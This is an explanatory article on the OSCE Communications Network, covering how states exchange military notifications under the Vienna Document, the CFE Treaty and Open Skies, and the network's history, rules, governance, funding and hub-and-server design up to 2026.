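# The OSCE Communications Network: how states exchange military notifications, and whether an AI compute agreement would need a similar channel

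## What the network is and which agreements it serves

The OSCE Communications Network is a secure computer network that governments in Europe, North America and parts of Asia use to send each other official messages, mostly about their armed forces. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states with its secretariat in Vienna, operates it. States send most of these messages to meet commitments they have made to one another since 1990, such as announcing large exercises in advance and reporting their troops and weapons each year.

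Cold Response 2026, a winter exercise held in northern Norway from 9 to 19 March, shows what announcing a military exercise involves. Norway's *Statement on Norwegian Exercise Cold Response 2026* (2026) put the planned numbers at about 11,850 troops on land in Norway and about 25,000 people in total, including naval forces and the troops in Finland. Russia borders Norway and would have to guess why so many soldiers were gathering if Norway didn't explain. So Norway had to tell 56 other governments, including Russia's, early enough for them to ask questions and in a form that all of them could read. It sent a detailed written overview in November 2025, according to the Norwegian Armed Forces' *International Observers Follow Cold Response 2026* (2026). It also filed formal notices under the Vienna Document, the main OSCE agreement on military transparency, the latest with the reference CBM/NO/26/0003/F25/O.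 In February its military adviser described the exercise to the other delegations in Vienna, and in March seven observers from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova and Serbia came to watch.

Belarus did much the same six months earlier for Zapad 2025, a joint exercise with Russia. The defence official Valery Revenko, as quoted in BelTA's *Set of measures taken by Belarus to make Zapad 2025 army exercise* (2025), said that Belarus had used the OSCE network 42 days before the start to send the details, including a figure of 6,850 participants, and to invite all 56 other states to observe. Belarus had first announced more than 13,000 troops, a size at which the host must invite observers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* (2025). After Belarus halved the plan, the exercise may have dropped below the level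 at which it had to notify other states at all, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad-2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* (2025).

According to TASS's *Up to 7,000 servicemen participate in Zapad 2025 drills in Belarus* (2025), Revenko also said that Belarus asked Poland on 8 September to explain troop movements near the border, and that Poland answered every question within the deadline. He had little reason to invent a helpful Polish reply, although he was arguing that his own government was open, and BelTA and TASS are state news agencies.

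The OSCE's *Communications Network* page reports around 150 end-user stations in almost all of the 57 participating states' capitals. Its users are foreign and defence ministries, the military verification agencies that carry out inspections and receive foreign inspectors, and more recently the ministries and agencies responsible for cybersecurity. Each station encrypts its traffic to and from servers in Vienna, and the network is available at all hours. It complements embassies and other diplomatic channels, which is why Norwegian diplomats also briefed Russia in person, in Moscow and in Vienna.

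The OSCE grew out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of East-West meetings that produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Act is a political commitment, not a treaty, and the states that accept it call themselves participating States rather than members. They take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Two OSCE bodies matter most for the network. The Forum for Security Co-operation, in which all 57 states sit, decides on military matters. It began work in September 1992 with 52 states (Simonet, 2022, *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)*). The Conflict Prevention Centre, part of the OSCE Secretariat, runs the network from day to day.

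In a 2026 article, the OSCE uses an episode from 1983 to explain why states should want such messages. By its account, Soviet leaders thought a large NATO exercise might be cover for a nuclear first strike and raised their alert levels, and the crisis passed because of luck and back-channel diplomacy. An advance notice gives the other side a stated size, place and end date to check against what it learns from its own satellites and inspectors, though the notice cannot prove that the exercise is harmless.

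### Notifications and annual exchanges

The network carries two kinds of message. A state sends a notification to tell other states about one event, plan or request, such as an exercise, an accident or a demand to inspect. In an annual exchange, every state sends data to all the others, whether or not anything has happened.

The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) requires states to exchange military information by 15 December each year, describing their forces as of 1 January. Each state lists its land formations and combat units down to the brigade or regiment, with their normal location, authorised peacetime strength, place in the chain of command and numbers of each type of major weapon. It also reports its plans for deploying new weapons, and sends its military budget within two months of national approval.

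Notifications have shorter deadlines, which start when an event occurs. A state worried by unusual troop movements may ask for an explanation, and the answer must come within 48 hours. The Vienna Document 1990 (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS) allows 24 hours for the reply to an inspection request and lets the inspectors into the country 36 hours after the request. A table of brigades is still useful if it arrives a week late, but an inspection request is not, so a communications system for such requests needs someone on duty at night.

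A notification that a brigade is moving means little to a reader who does not know the brigade's usual location and size, which the annual data provide. Each November, states also exchange calendars of the exercises they plan for the following year, and the larger exercises then need separate notifications. Under the 1990 text, states must announce any exercise of more than 40,000 troops in November of the second calendar year before it takes place. Norway followed that timetable for Cold Response 2022, giving notice in November 2020, because the exercise might have exceeded 40,000 troops, and again on 12 November 2021 (Norway, 2022).

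At first, the network carried only some of this. Under the 1990 text, states were to send the calendars and the invitations to observers through diplomatic channels. The OSCE's *Confidence- and security-building* page now describes the annual exchange of military information as running through the network, and Belarus says it used the network for its Zapad invitations too.

### The agreements behind the messages

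The network began as part of the Vienna Document, which let states agree among themselves to use it for other purposes. They did so from the beginning, as the Forum acknowledged in a decision of 5 May 1999 (OSCE, *Решение No. 4/99*, Russian text). Five months later, the Forum adopted a separate document on the network (OSCE, journal of the *264th Plenary Meeting of the Forum*, 1999).

The network's traffic now comes from five sets of commitments, which differ in how strongly they bind states. The treaties on conventional forces and on Open Skies bind their parties under international law. The Vienna Document and the Global Exchange of Military Information are political commitments that took effect without ratification by parliaments, and a government that ignores them does not violate a treaty. The cyber measures are voluntary.

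The Vienna Document covers all 57 states. It provides for an annual exchange of military information, advance notice of larger military activities, observation, inspections and consultation in a crisis. It applies to Europe, the adjoining sea and air space and, since 1992, Central Asia, so forces at home in the United States and Canada fall outside it. The states are supposed to reissue the text at least every five years, according to the OSCE's *Key documents* page, but they last did so in 2011 and have made several smaller updates since. An article that the OSCE published in 2010 said that modern exercises were seldom large enough to require notification, and that the deployments before the Russian-Georgian war of August 2008 had not required states to invite observers. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, still sees the OSCE as a place where states could reassess these rules. In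 late 2026 the document still formally applies to all participating States, although some withhold data from others. Russia's delegation to the OSCE has complained that Czechia, Poland and Ukraine mark certain documents as not for all participating States.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, is the agreement that limited weapons. In the preamble to the *CFE Treaty* (1990), NATO and Warsaw Pact states set themselves overall limits of 40,000 battle tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 40,000 artillery pieces, 13,600 combat aircraft and 4,000 attack helicopters in the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. Thirty states ratified it, and they destroyed about 50,000 weapon systems in its early years. Data exchanges let each party check the others' holdings against the limits. Russia withdrew in 2023 and many of the remaining parties have since suspended the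 treaty's operation, so it has ended as a system between Russia and NATO.

The Treaty on Open Skies of March 1992 lets a party fly an unarmed aircraft over any part of another party's territory at short notice and take photographs. These flights require requests and replies, which are forms of notification. The OSCE counts 35 ratifications and, since 2020, several withdrawals, including those of the United States and Russia. The treaty remains in force for the other parties, but it no longer covers the two states whose forces they most wanted photographed.

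Under the Global Exchange of Military Information, which the CSCE states adopted on 28 November 1994, each participating State reports its major weapons, personnel and command structure every April, both on its own territory and worldwide. The exchange therefore covers British units in the South Atlantic and American units in Japan, which the Vienna Document's tables do not. But, as Simonet notes, it is subject to no limits and no verification. The commitment formally still applies to all 57 states.

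The political commitments have kept all their members while both treaties have lost some, partly because of procedure. A state leaves a treaty by giving formal notice, so everyone knows it has left. The Vienna Document has no withdrawal procedure, so a government that stops complying still counts as a member, and full membership in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the exchange works.

The network's newest use is for cyber measures, which have little to do with troops. From 2013 on, the OSCE states agreed on a list of steps, such as exchanging national terminology, to keep incidents in computer networks from turning into conflicts between governments. Measure 10 names the Communications Network as one platform on which states will "voluntarily exchange views". Taking part is optional for all 57 states. The measures remain in use in 2026, and the OSCE calls the network's role in cyber notifications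 crucial. The cyber measures show that the network can take on a subject its designers never considered, at least when the new obligation is light.

### From the first proposals to 2026

Both blocs raised the idea of a common channel in their opening proposals on 9 March 1989, months before the Cold War ended, according to Vetschera's *Ten Years of the Conflict Prevention Centre* (2002). The Western states asked for better means of communication, while Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary asked for a special system to clear up "doubts or apprehensions on any side". Romania and the neutral states made similar requests by July. Vetschera, who took part in the work, traces the concept to the hot line between Washington and Moscow, which governments wanted to extend to all their capitals.

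It is not entirely clear when the network was established. The OSCE says the Netherlands established it in 1992. Another OSCE page, *Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures produces Vienna Document 1990*, lists the network among the new features of the Vienna Document 1992. But the states had already promised in November 1990 that they "will establish" a network, and on 4 March 1992 they wrote that they "have established" it.

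Records from 1991 support the earlier date, at least for the hardware. Tech Monitor's *CSCE gets network from Cap Gemini Sogeti and H-P* (1991), a trade report of 6 November, describes the two contractors finishing the installation for the then 38 states at a cost of $1.35 million. Diplomats discussed the network in detail at a meeting in Vienna a week later, and a Swiss record of the meeting, Dodis' *Première réunion annuelle d'évaluation de l'application des MDCS, Vienne, du 11–13.11.1991* (1991), has an unofficial status report on the network attached. Most likely, the equipment was in place by the end of 1991 and the OSCE counts from the start of regular service, but this is a guess, and the trade report does not mention the Dutch government. On either date, the states had a working system roughly one to two years after agreeing to set one up.

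| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1990 | The CSCE states adopt the first Vienna Document, with its promise of a network; NATO and Warsaw Pact states sign the CFE Treaty |
| March 1991 | The Conflict Prevention Centre opens in Vienna |
| November 1991 | Contractors finish installing the network for 38 states |
| March 1992 | The Vienna Document 1992 refers to the network as established; states sign the Treaty on Open Skies |
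| November 1994 | The CSCE states adopt the Global Exchange of Military Information |
| 1995 | The CSCE becomes the OSCE |
| October 1999 | The Forum for Security Co-operation adopts a separate document on the network |
| 2011 | The states reissue the Vienna Document for the last time to date |
| 2013 | The OSCE states adopt their first cyber confidence-building measures |
| 2023 | Russia withdraws from the CFE Treaty |
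| 2024 | The OSCE brings iMARS, a digital tool for military data exchange, into use on the network |
| 2026 | About 150 stations connect almost all of the 57 capitals |

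## The rules for using the network, and who runs and pays for it

The states set out the rules for using the network in Chapter IX of the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992 of the negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1992). The chapter has eight short paragraphs, numbered 143 to 150, and gives no reasons for the rules, so readers have to infer each rule's purpose from the rest of the document.

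### Chapter IX, rule by rule

Paragraph 143 describes direct links between capitals for messages about "agreed measures", the document's term for the states' commitments to one another. With these links, a duty officer can send a message to every government from one desk. The alternative was to send everything through embassies, which works well for one recipient but badly for many. Under paragraph 17, a state that asks another to explain unusual troop movements must copy the request to all the other states without delay, and the other state must do the same with its reply. Forty-eight states adopted the 1992 text, so each request and reply had to reach 47 governments, including those of Monaco and San Marino, where few countries keep an embassy.

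Under the same paragraph, the network complements diplomatic channels and does not replace them. A computer failure is therefore a poor excuse for missing a deadline, since ambassadors can still deliver the message. States promised only that they would "preferably" use the network for questions about unusual activity, reports of hazardous incidents and everything to do with compliance and verification. That word probably mattered in the spring of 1992, because a government that had no station yet could still comply by sending a diplomat. Contractors had installed the network for 38 states the previous November, and ten former Soviet republics had joined the CSCE since then. A chairman's statement annexed to the document acknowledges that practical problems might arise at first on the territory of new participating States.

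Paragraph 144 requires each state to name a contact point that can send and receive messages 24 hours a day. This matters for evaluation visits, in which up to two officers spend up to 12 hours at a brigade or similar unit to check it against the annual data. The visiting state gives five days' notice, and the host must answer within 48 hours of receiving the request. If a request arrived on a Friday evening at an office that was closed until Monday, the host would either miss the deadline or claim that it received the request on Monday and that the 48 hours started then. Having someone on duty at all hours leaves much less room for this dispute. States must also announce a change of contact point in advance, so that messages don't go to an office that has moved.

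Under paragraph 148, messages on the network count as official communications of the state that sends them. If an officer in one capital replies that a column of tanks is on its way to a training ground, the government can't later dismiss the reply as the officer's personal opinion. The recipient can also act on the message without waiting for a signed note from the embassy.

Paragraph 148 also lets a state reject a message that has nothing to do with an agreed measure, provided it informs the other participating States. Without this right, a government could fill the network with protest notes or propaganda, and duty officers elsewhere would have to search through them for an inspection request. The duty to inform the others protects the sender, because a state can't quietly discard an awkward question and later claim it was off topic. However, the paragraph names nobody to decide whether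 a message is relevant. Two states that disagree can only argue about it in front of the others, for instance at the annual meeting on how states carry out the Vienna Document, where paragraph 150 allows them to raise any aspect of the network.

Under paragraph 149, states "may agree among themselves" to use the network for other purposes. This saved them from building a separate system for each new agreement, or reopening the Vienna Document whenever they wanted to send other kinds of message. The wording doesn't clearly require all of them to agree, which suited the parties to the CFE Treaty, who were only some of the CSCE states. The remaining paragraphs let states write in any of six languages, with agreed formats to reduce the need for translation. They also refer to separate documents for how the costs are shared.

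### What changed by 1999

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) replaces the old chapter with two paragraphs in its final provisions. In paragraph 151, the states say they "will use" the network for messages about the measures in the document, still as a complement to diplomatic channels. In paragraph 152, they leave the network's use and arrangements to "the relevant OSCE documents".

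This made the obligation to use the network firmer, at least on paper, but the states did not make the same change throughout the text. Under paragraph 136, they are still to send messages about compliance and verification "preferably" through the network, as in 1992. A government could therefore cite paragraph 136 to defend sending an inspection request through its embassy, though another government could cite paragraph 151 to object.

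Paragraphs 151 and 152 don't cover contact points at night, official messages or the right to reject. Such details now belong in other documents, and the journal of the OSCE's *916th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019) shows that there were at least two layers of these by 2019. In the upper layer, the Forum for Security Co-operation's Decision No. 5/99 committed the states to connecting to the network and to using it efficiently and cost-effectively for treaty and agreement notifications. The OSCE Communications Group, a body of experts from the delegations, drew up the layer below, the Standard Operating Procedures.

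This arrangement lets the states replace a server or change a procedure without renegotiating a document that also covers tank numbers and troop inspections. But readers can't learn how the network operates from the Vienna Document alone.

### The CFE Treaty's rule on channels

The parties to the CFE Treaty signed it on 19 November 1990, two days after the CSCE states adopted the first Vienna Document. The network did not exist yet, but Article XVII allowed for it. The article requires the parties to send all information and notifications in writing, through diplomatic channels or other official channels that they designate, "including in particular a communications network" to be set up later (FCDO, 1993).

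The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, in FAS's copy, lists at length what the parties must report, but it names no channel of its own and refers back to Article XVII for the method of sending. Some of the deadlines are long enough for an embassy to deliver the notice in time. A party had to announce a permanent reorganisation of its forces at least 42 days ahead, and it had five days to report that a unit's holdings of tanks or another weapon limited by the treaty had changed by 10% or more.

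So the legally binding treaty left governments more freedom over the channel than the politically binding document of 1999 did, probably because nobody could make the parties use a system that contractors had not yet installed. The parties could still easily agree on message formats later, because the protocol treats a change of format as a minor technical matter. The Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the parties, could approve such a change by consensus, whereas a normal amendment to the treaty needed ratification by every party.

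Under Article XIII, each party is responsible for its own information, and a party that receives information does not thereby validate or accept it. Chapter IX does not include this principle. Without it, a government might have hesitated to acknowledge a table of brigades that it believed to be false, or the sender might have presented the acknowledgement as agreement. An official message on the network likewise commits the government that sends it, but is not proof that what it reports about the troops is true.

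### Who decides, and who keeps the network running

From the start, the states kept control of the network and gave the Conflict Prevention Centre the practical work. In a supplement to the Charter of Paris, the summit declaration of November 1990, the CSCE states listed support for the network among the Centre's initial tasks. They gave "overall responsibility" for the network to a committee of representatives from every state, which also supervised the Centre's staff. The Forum for Security Co-operation now makes decisions about the network by consensus.

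The Communications Group, an informal body under the Forum made up of experts from the national delegations, oversees the network. According to the OSCE, the Conflict Prevention Centre chairs the Group. The Group held its 83rd meeting on 9 and 10 May 2019, and a representative of the Centre reported on it to the Forum two weeks later. Governments can settle most technical questions there, among people who know the equipment, before ambassadors have to vote.

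The Communications Network Unit in Vienna runs the network from day to day. The OSCE's *Senior Communications Network Officer* (2019), an advertisement for the head of the unit, grades the post P4, a middle rank among the organization's professional staff, which suggests a small unit. The officer manages the network's budget programme, advises the delegations and arranges major contracts for all of them, so that governments do not each have to find a supplier. Candidates needed at least eight years of technical experience and extensive knowledge of arms control policy. Only nationals of participating States may apply, and nobody may hold the post for more than seven years because the OSCE rotates its staff.

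The Forum's early decisions concerned equipment. In 1998 it adopted OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 3/98*, on the network's technical requirements. In June 2001 it approved a back-up procedure to keep the network running while talks resumed on the second phase of a modernisation, and it extended the procedure a year later. According to the German text of OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 12/02*, the Forum endorsed a project team's recommendation to modernise the system by building a virtual private network, which carries encrypted traffic over shared lines. The recommendation was to build it on the basis of a bid that had already won the selection.

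The old system had to keep running until the new one was ready, but the contract for communications services to the central mail server was due to expire on 31 December 2002. The OSCE's *Decision No. 14/02* (2002), adopted six weeks before that date, allowed the Conflict Prevention Centre to continue the services until 30 June 2003. The Forum also told the Communications Group to produce a plan with dates, countries and a procedure for the switch. Three weeks later, in the OSCE's *Decision No. 19/02* (2002), it authorised the Secretariat to continue the services "as needed", with no end date. Both decisions limited the spending to resources already in the budget. The states agreed both times, but even keeping a mail server connected required every state's agreement, so a single government could have held up the decision for reasons of its own.

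In 2017 the Forum took up the new subject of cyber security in its Decision No. 5/17. The OSCE states had prepared for this in their cyber measures of March 2016, which envisaged exchanging views over the network, but only "subject to the relevant OSCE decision". The measures therefore did not open the network to such exchanges on their own. This procedure was more cautious than paragraph 149 of the 1992 text might suggest.

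Radicevic (2018), in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States*, explains that governments wanted a secure channel for cyber incidents because the first hours after an attack matter most, and officials are then most likely to misunderstand what has happened and blame the wrong state. Three of the OSCE's sixteen cyber measures are meant to work together in such a case. They provide for consultations, a list of contact points, and a secure means of communication between them. If a country's power grid failed, its ministry could then question the state it suspects within hours. Radicevic also doubts that there will ever be a cyber equivalent of the Treaty on Open Skies, because cyber tools are hard to see or count. Being able to ask questions is therefore relatively more important for cyber tools than for tanks. The answers may still be unreliable, since a government that carried out an attack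 has good reason to deny it.

### When a station goes silent

On 22 May 2019 the Forum adopted Decision No. 3/19, which created a reminding mechanism. It sets out what happens when a state's main station stays disconnected for more than an hour during the OSCE's business hours, when the station disconnects repeatedly, or when nobody can reach the state's contact points.

The Conflict Prevention Centre first speaks to the state and offers technical or administrative help. If the problem continues for two weeks without an explanation, the Centre informs the chair of the Forum, who has another two weeks to send a reminder letter. If the state still has not explained itself four weeks after the letter, the chair contacts it directly to ask why and whether it needs help. By then, up to eight weeks may have passed, and the state faces no penalty at any stage. The Forum hears about the letters and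 any replies, but about the direct contacts only "in a general manner".

The mechanism seems designed for stations that fall silent because of a fault, a staff shortage or neglect, and a phone call and an offer of help are sensible responses to such problems. The mechanism is much too slow for a state with a 48-hour deadline to meet. It also doesn't help much when a state has a working station but doesn't use it, although the Forum described the mechanism as applying to agreed measures in general.

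Armenia brought a complaint of that sort to the same meeting. It accused Azerbaijan of holding an exercise with more than 10,000 personnel, 150 tanks and other armoured vehicles and up to 200 artillery pieces without the 42 days' notice that the Vienna Document requires. Armenia took the figures from the Azerbaijani defence ministry's website. The two countries were in open conflict over territory, and the journal records that Azerbaijan replied but not what it said, so the complaint alone does not prove a violation. But if Armenia was right, the mechanism would not have raised an alert in Vienna, because all three of its triggers concern stations and contact points.

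### Who pays

Paragraph 145 of the 1992 text refers to two earlier decisions, CSCE/WV/Dec.2 and CSCE/WV/Dec.4, for how the states share the network's costs. The general scale the CSCE adopted for its own expenses in November 1990 gives an idea of how the states divided bills at the time. France, Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each paid 9.1%, more than half between them, while Luxembourg paid 0.62%. On that scale, the network's reported installation cost of $1.35 million would have come to about $123,000 for each of the six and about $8,400 for Luxembourg. The network's own scale may have been different, but on any plausible division the amounts were tiny compared with a defence budget.

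The network now has its own programme in the OSCE's Unified Budget, which also pays for the Secretariat, the field missions and the institutions that deal with human rights and elections. The Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular political body, adopts this budget by consensus. It also approved a supplementary budget for the network's modernisation in *Permanent Council Decision No. 492*. So the Forum can decide what the network should do, but funding requires a separate decision by the Permanent Council, where governments may be arguing about matters unrelated to military notifications.

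Such arguments left the OSCE without an agreed budget for years. The last budget before the dispute dated from 2021, and the states did not agree on another until 19 March 2026. The new budget was about 10% smaller, and the OSCE announced that month that more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave, with cuts across all its executive structures. In October, Kantaria still described a financial crisis (*Consensus or Collapse?*, 2026).

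The states agreed much faster on the 2027 budget, which they adopted on 27 November 2026 (OSCE, 2026). Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, put it at €123.2 million, 0.1% more than in 2026, according to the Russian outlet Vesti (Мамров, 2026). He said that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its comments, and that spending on the OSCE's humanitarian institutions, which Moscow criticizes, would stay at the 2026 level. Polyansky was presenting the result as a Russian success, but his account fits how consensus works, since a government can withhold its approval of the whole budget until it gets its way on one part.

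Neither the March announcement nor Polyansky's account mentions the Communications Network. They don't show whether the unit in Vienna lost posts or whether the years without an agreed budget delayed work on the network.

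## Stations, servers and encryption

The network consists of stations in the capitals, three applications, and servers at what the OSCE calls a secure location in Vienna. The OSCE describes each station as a PC with a cryptographic device. The encrypted traffic crosses the public internet, so a ministry doesn't need a private line to Vienna.

The three applications are custom-made. The first carries formal messages under the arms control agreements and the cyber measures, states use the second to submit their annual data on forces, and the third is for analysing everything states have exchanged since the network began. The OSCE's *Invitation for pre-qualification, for the provision of Life-Cycle Support* (2021), a tender notice for software support, lists the Integrated Notification Application, Automated Data Systems and the Information Management and Reporting System (iMARS). These are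 almost certainly the same three applications in the same order, since the names fit the descriptions.

### One message from Oslo to Ankara

Suppose a duty officer in Oslo has to announce an exercise to the other 56 states. She opens the notification application, fills in a form and selects the recipients. The cryptographic device encrypts the message before it travels over the internet to Vienna. An internet provider can see that the Norwegian station is exchanging data with Vienna, but it can't read the data.

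The message reaches a mail server in Vienna. The Forum for Security Co-operation endorsed ten technical requirements for the network in the OSCE's *Decision No. 3/98* (1998), and several concern this stage. The system must be able to store and forward messages, so if the Turkish station is switched off, the server can keep Turkey's copy and deliver it later without the officer in Oslo having to resend it. The network must also confirm deliveries, indicate failures and support checks on where a message came from, and the central server must keep a complete log of transactions. Each copy then leaves Vienna encrypted, and the device in Ankara decrypts Turkey's for the officer on duty.

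If two governments disagree about when a request arrived, and therefore when a 48-hour deadline started, they can check the log, which neither of them maintains. But a confirmation of delivery probably shows only that the message reached a station, not that anybody has read it.

The requirements date from 1998, and the OSCE has since replaced much of the equipment, so parts of this route may have changed. The network still seems to use a central mail server. In an undated but fairly recent job advertisement, *Senior Network Management Assistant (G6)*, the OSCE asks for an advanced understanding of Microsoft Exchange Server 2019, which is mail server software.

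A state without a station can still receive messages. The sender adds the Conflict Prevention Centre as a recipient, and the Centre passes the message on. The Forum's separate document on the network, *Dokument über das OSZE-Kommunikationsnetz* (1999), sets out this procedure.

### Whether the servers can read the messages

The OSCE's public descriptions don't make clear whether messages are readable on the servers in Vienna. The cryptographic devices may protect each leg of the journey separately, in which case equipment in Vienna decrypts each message on arrival, the server handles it as readable text, and the equipment encrypts it again for the next leg. Or the network may use end-to-end encryption, in which case only the sender and the recipients hold the keys and the server forwards messages it can't decrypt.

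Most of the evidence favours the first possibility. The OSCE describes the encryption as covering communication "to and from Vienna", not from capital to capital. It also says that the Conflict Prevention Centre uses iMARS, which runs on the network, to produce monthly, quarterly and annual reports from the information that states exchange. The Centre would have to be able to read the data to do this. It was already compiling data from the exchanges two decades earlier, according to *The Forum for Security Co-operation* (Kurz 2003). In its advertisement for the assistant's post, the OSCE says that one unit both manages the network and prepares overviews of the exchanged military information.

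This doesn't prove that the Centre in Vienna can read every message, because it might receive the data for its reports as an ordinary addressee without being able to read messages between two capitals. The 1999 rule about adding the Centre as a recipient would fit that reading, but the mail server was then in The Hague, so the Centre did not operate it and would have needed its own copy anyway.

The staff in Vienna also have some access to the stations themselves. *Network Management Officer* (2022), another OSCE job advertisement, lists duties that include software updates and backups for stations in the capitals, and helping users by "remote control of a user's computer". A technician who controls a computer remotely can normally see what is on its screen. It is not public whether the user has to approve each session.

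A prudent government would therefore assume that Vienna can read what it sends. This hardly matters for an exercise notice, which goes to 56 other governments anyway. It matters more if one ministry privately asks another about a cyber attack, or if a state wants only some of the others to see a document.

### From The Hague to Vienna

The first design, set out in Annex II of the Vienna Document 1990 (OSCE copy), was much more open. The states chose X.25, a standard for public data networks that split messages into small packets and sent them over shared lines. Such networks were common before the internet spread. The states wanted one central switch for all messages and, in each capital, a computer that was at least PC-compatible. They also wrote that "No encryption is required." Address codes were meant to keep messages private, and the system was to protect messages against alteration.

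The choice made some sense, though the annex contains no reasons for it. Most messages went to all the other CSCE governments, so a spy working for one of them would learn little by tapping the line. Altering a message was more dangerous, because if someone changed 9,000 troops to 90,000, the recipients might put their own forces on alert. However, an address code only determines where a message goes and does not stop a telephone company from reading it.

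The two contractors named by Tech Monitor installed the equipment in 1991, and the Dutch foreign ministry then ran the network from The Hague. In a decision of 20 June 2001, the Forum thanked the ministry for ten years of work on the network (OSCE, 2001). This is further evidence that the work began in 1991 rather than 1992, although ten may be a round number.

In 1998 the states, wanting more protection, endorsed requirements that include methods to keep messages private and prevent unauthorised access, but don't specify a type of encryption. The OSCE also dropped the reference to X.25 and asked only for commonly used and officially recognised standards, which allowed the use of internet technology.

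Money was probably another reason to change. Under the 1999 document, the states shared the cost of the central server, but each had to buy and maintain its own station and train the staff. The OSCE also charged each state for transmission from its station to the server and from the server to the recipients. An accounting module on the server calculated the second charge, and the Conflict Prevention Centre sent the bill once a year. Announcing an exercise to more than 50 governments therefore meant paying for more than 50 deliveries. The sums may have been small, but a poor country with few exercises to announce had little reason to join.

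In June 2000 the Forum asked its technical experts to plan an upgrade. A year later nobody had carried out that decision, and the Netherlands announced that it would stop running the mail server on 1 July 2001. The Forum adopted a back-up plan eleven days before that date. The plan was to move the server from The Hague to the premises of a company in Vienna, which the states had not yet chosen, and to keep the X.25 connections for the time being. The Secretariat had until 1 October to set up a team of two specialists, whom the Dutch staff would train. The Forum also asked the Secretary General to request an extra €350,000.

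The decision does not specify who was to look after the server between July and October, or the date of the physical move, which was to follow once talks on the next phase of modernisation had resumed. The network evidently stayed in use, since the Forum extended the back-up arrangement a year later, but public records don't show whether the server went out of service during the move.

The new system was the virtual private network that the Forum endorsed in July 2002. In its decision, *Modernisierung des OSZE-Kommunikationsnetzes* (OSCE, 2002), the Forum asked for an additional €120,000 and hoped to finish within six to twelve months of awarding the contract. It put the Secretariat in charge of operating the new network, so no single government would run it again.

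Accounts differ on when the change took place. Kurz wrote that the network received internet-based technology during 2002. But the OSCE's *Extension of the Back-up Procedure* (2002) shows that in November of that year the Forum was still asking for a detailed plan for a transition "early in 2003". Kurz was probably describing the decision and perhaps the first installations, and most capitals must have switched later. He also reported that only about two-thirds of the states had a connection at the time, which would be roughly 37 of the 55, and that people hoped more would join because of the new technology. Today almost all the capitals have a connection. Cheaper transmission may have helped, but there is no public survey of why governments joined.

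Few public documents cover the following years. In 2016 the OSCE looked for a company to support the Integrated Notification Application for five years, according to its tender notice (OSCE, 2016). The version on the United Nations procurement site, *Request for pre-qualification* (OSCE, 2016), shows that the OSCE extended the deadline to the end of September. In December 2021, when a five-year contract from 2016 would have been about to end, it sought support for all three applications together for up to five years. The notices don't list the winning companies or the prices. They also don't show when the OSCE first installed the applications or how much of the software it has rewritten since.

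| Feature | Plan of 1990 | Requirements of 1998 | More recent descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Public X.25 data networks | Any commonly used, recognised standard | Public internet |
| Centre | One message switch | One central mail server | Servers at a secure site in Vienna |
| Privacy | Address codes, no encryption | Methods to ensure privacy, unspecified | A cryptographic device at each station |
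| Delivery | Store and forward | Store and forward, with confirmation | Not described in detail |
| Records | None specified | Complete transaction log | An application for analysing all past exchanges |

### Why the states chose a hub

The lines, the encryption and the operator have all changed since 1990, but the states have always routed every message through one central point instead of setting up a separate link between each pair of states.

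If there are n states, each needs a link to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every link twice, once from each end, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. For 57 states that is 57 × 56 / 2, or 1,596 links. With a hub, each state needs only one link to the centre, which makes 57. (The real network has around 150 connections, because many states have several stations.)

A direct link is simpler for two states, since a hub would need two links. With three states both designs need three links, and with four or more the hub needs fewer. The 38 states of 1991 would have needed 703 direct links, and growing to 57 states would have added 893 more, whereas the hub needed only 19 new ones. When a new state joins a hub, the other governments do not have to change their own stations.

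On the internet, a link is an agreement between two devices on how to recognise each other and which keys to use, so nobody has to lay a cable for it. Modern cryptography also makes direct links easier than the formula suggests, because each state can publish a single key that all the others use to encrypt messages to it. For all 1,596 pairs, 57 keys would be enough. The number of links was therefore a stronger argument in 1990 than it is now.

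The hub still saves a lot of work. Without one, the station in Oslo would have to deliver its exercise notice 56 times and keep trying whenever a recipient was offline. Fifty-seven governments would have to keep their software compatible without a common help desk. There would also be no central log, so two states that disagreed about a message would have only their own records.

### The price of a hub

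If the servers in Vienna fail, all the states lose the network. If the states were linked directly, a power cut in Vienna would affect only Austria's messages. The OSCE's staff make backups, replace ageing hardware and watch for stations that lose their connection. According to the OSCE, they also maintain a test system that matches the real one, so they can try out an update before it can disable the network. When they expect a long outage, they tell users to switch to other means of communication, according to the OSCE's 2022 advertisement. States can also send messages through their embassies.

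These measures should be enough for messages that can wait a day. They are weaker for urgent ones, because a backup helps staff restore lost data but doesn't deliver messages while they repair the server. A second set of servers in another place could keep delivering them. None of the OSCE's public descriptions mentions one, though the OSCE may have one and prefer not to disclose it.

A hub also makes its users dependent on whoever runs it. When the Netherlands withdrew in 2001 after a decade of running the hub, the other states had very little time to find a new host for the server, even though the Dutch were friendly to the project. A hostile operator could do more damage by delaying or reading messages, or by cutting off a government it disliked.

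The states have reduced this risk by controlling the operator jointly. The Secretariat runs the network, but its staff follow standards approved by the Communications Group and take direction from the states through that Group and a Configuration Control Board. Under the 2001 plan, the Viennese company was responsible for electricity, cooling and keeping intruders out, while the Secretariat's team administered the server and its security settings remotely. Experts from the delegations could visit the site. A visit can show where the server is and who guards it, but a visitor can't easily tell whether someone is copying its data. It is not public whether a company still houses the servers or whether visits continue.

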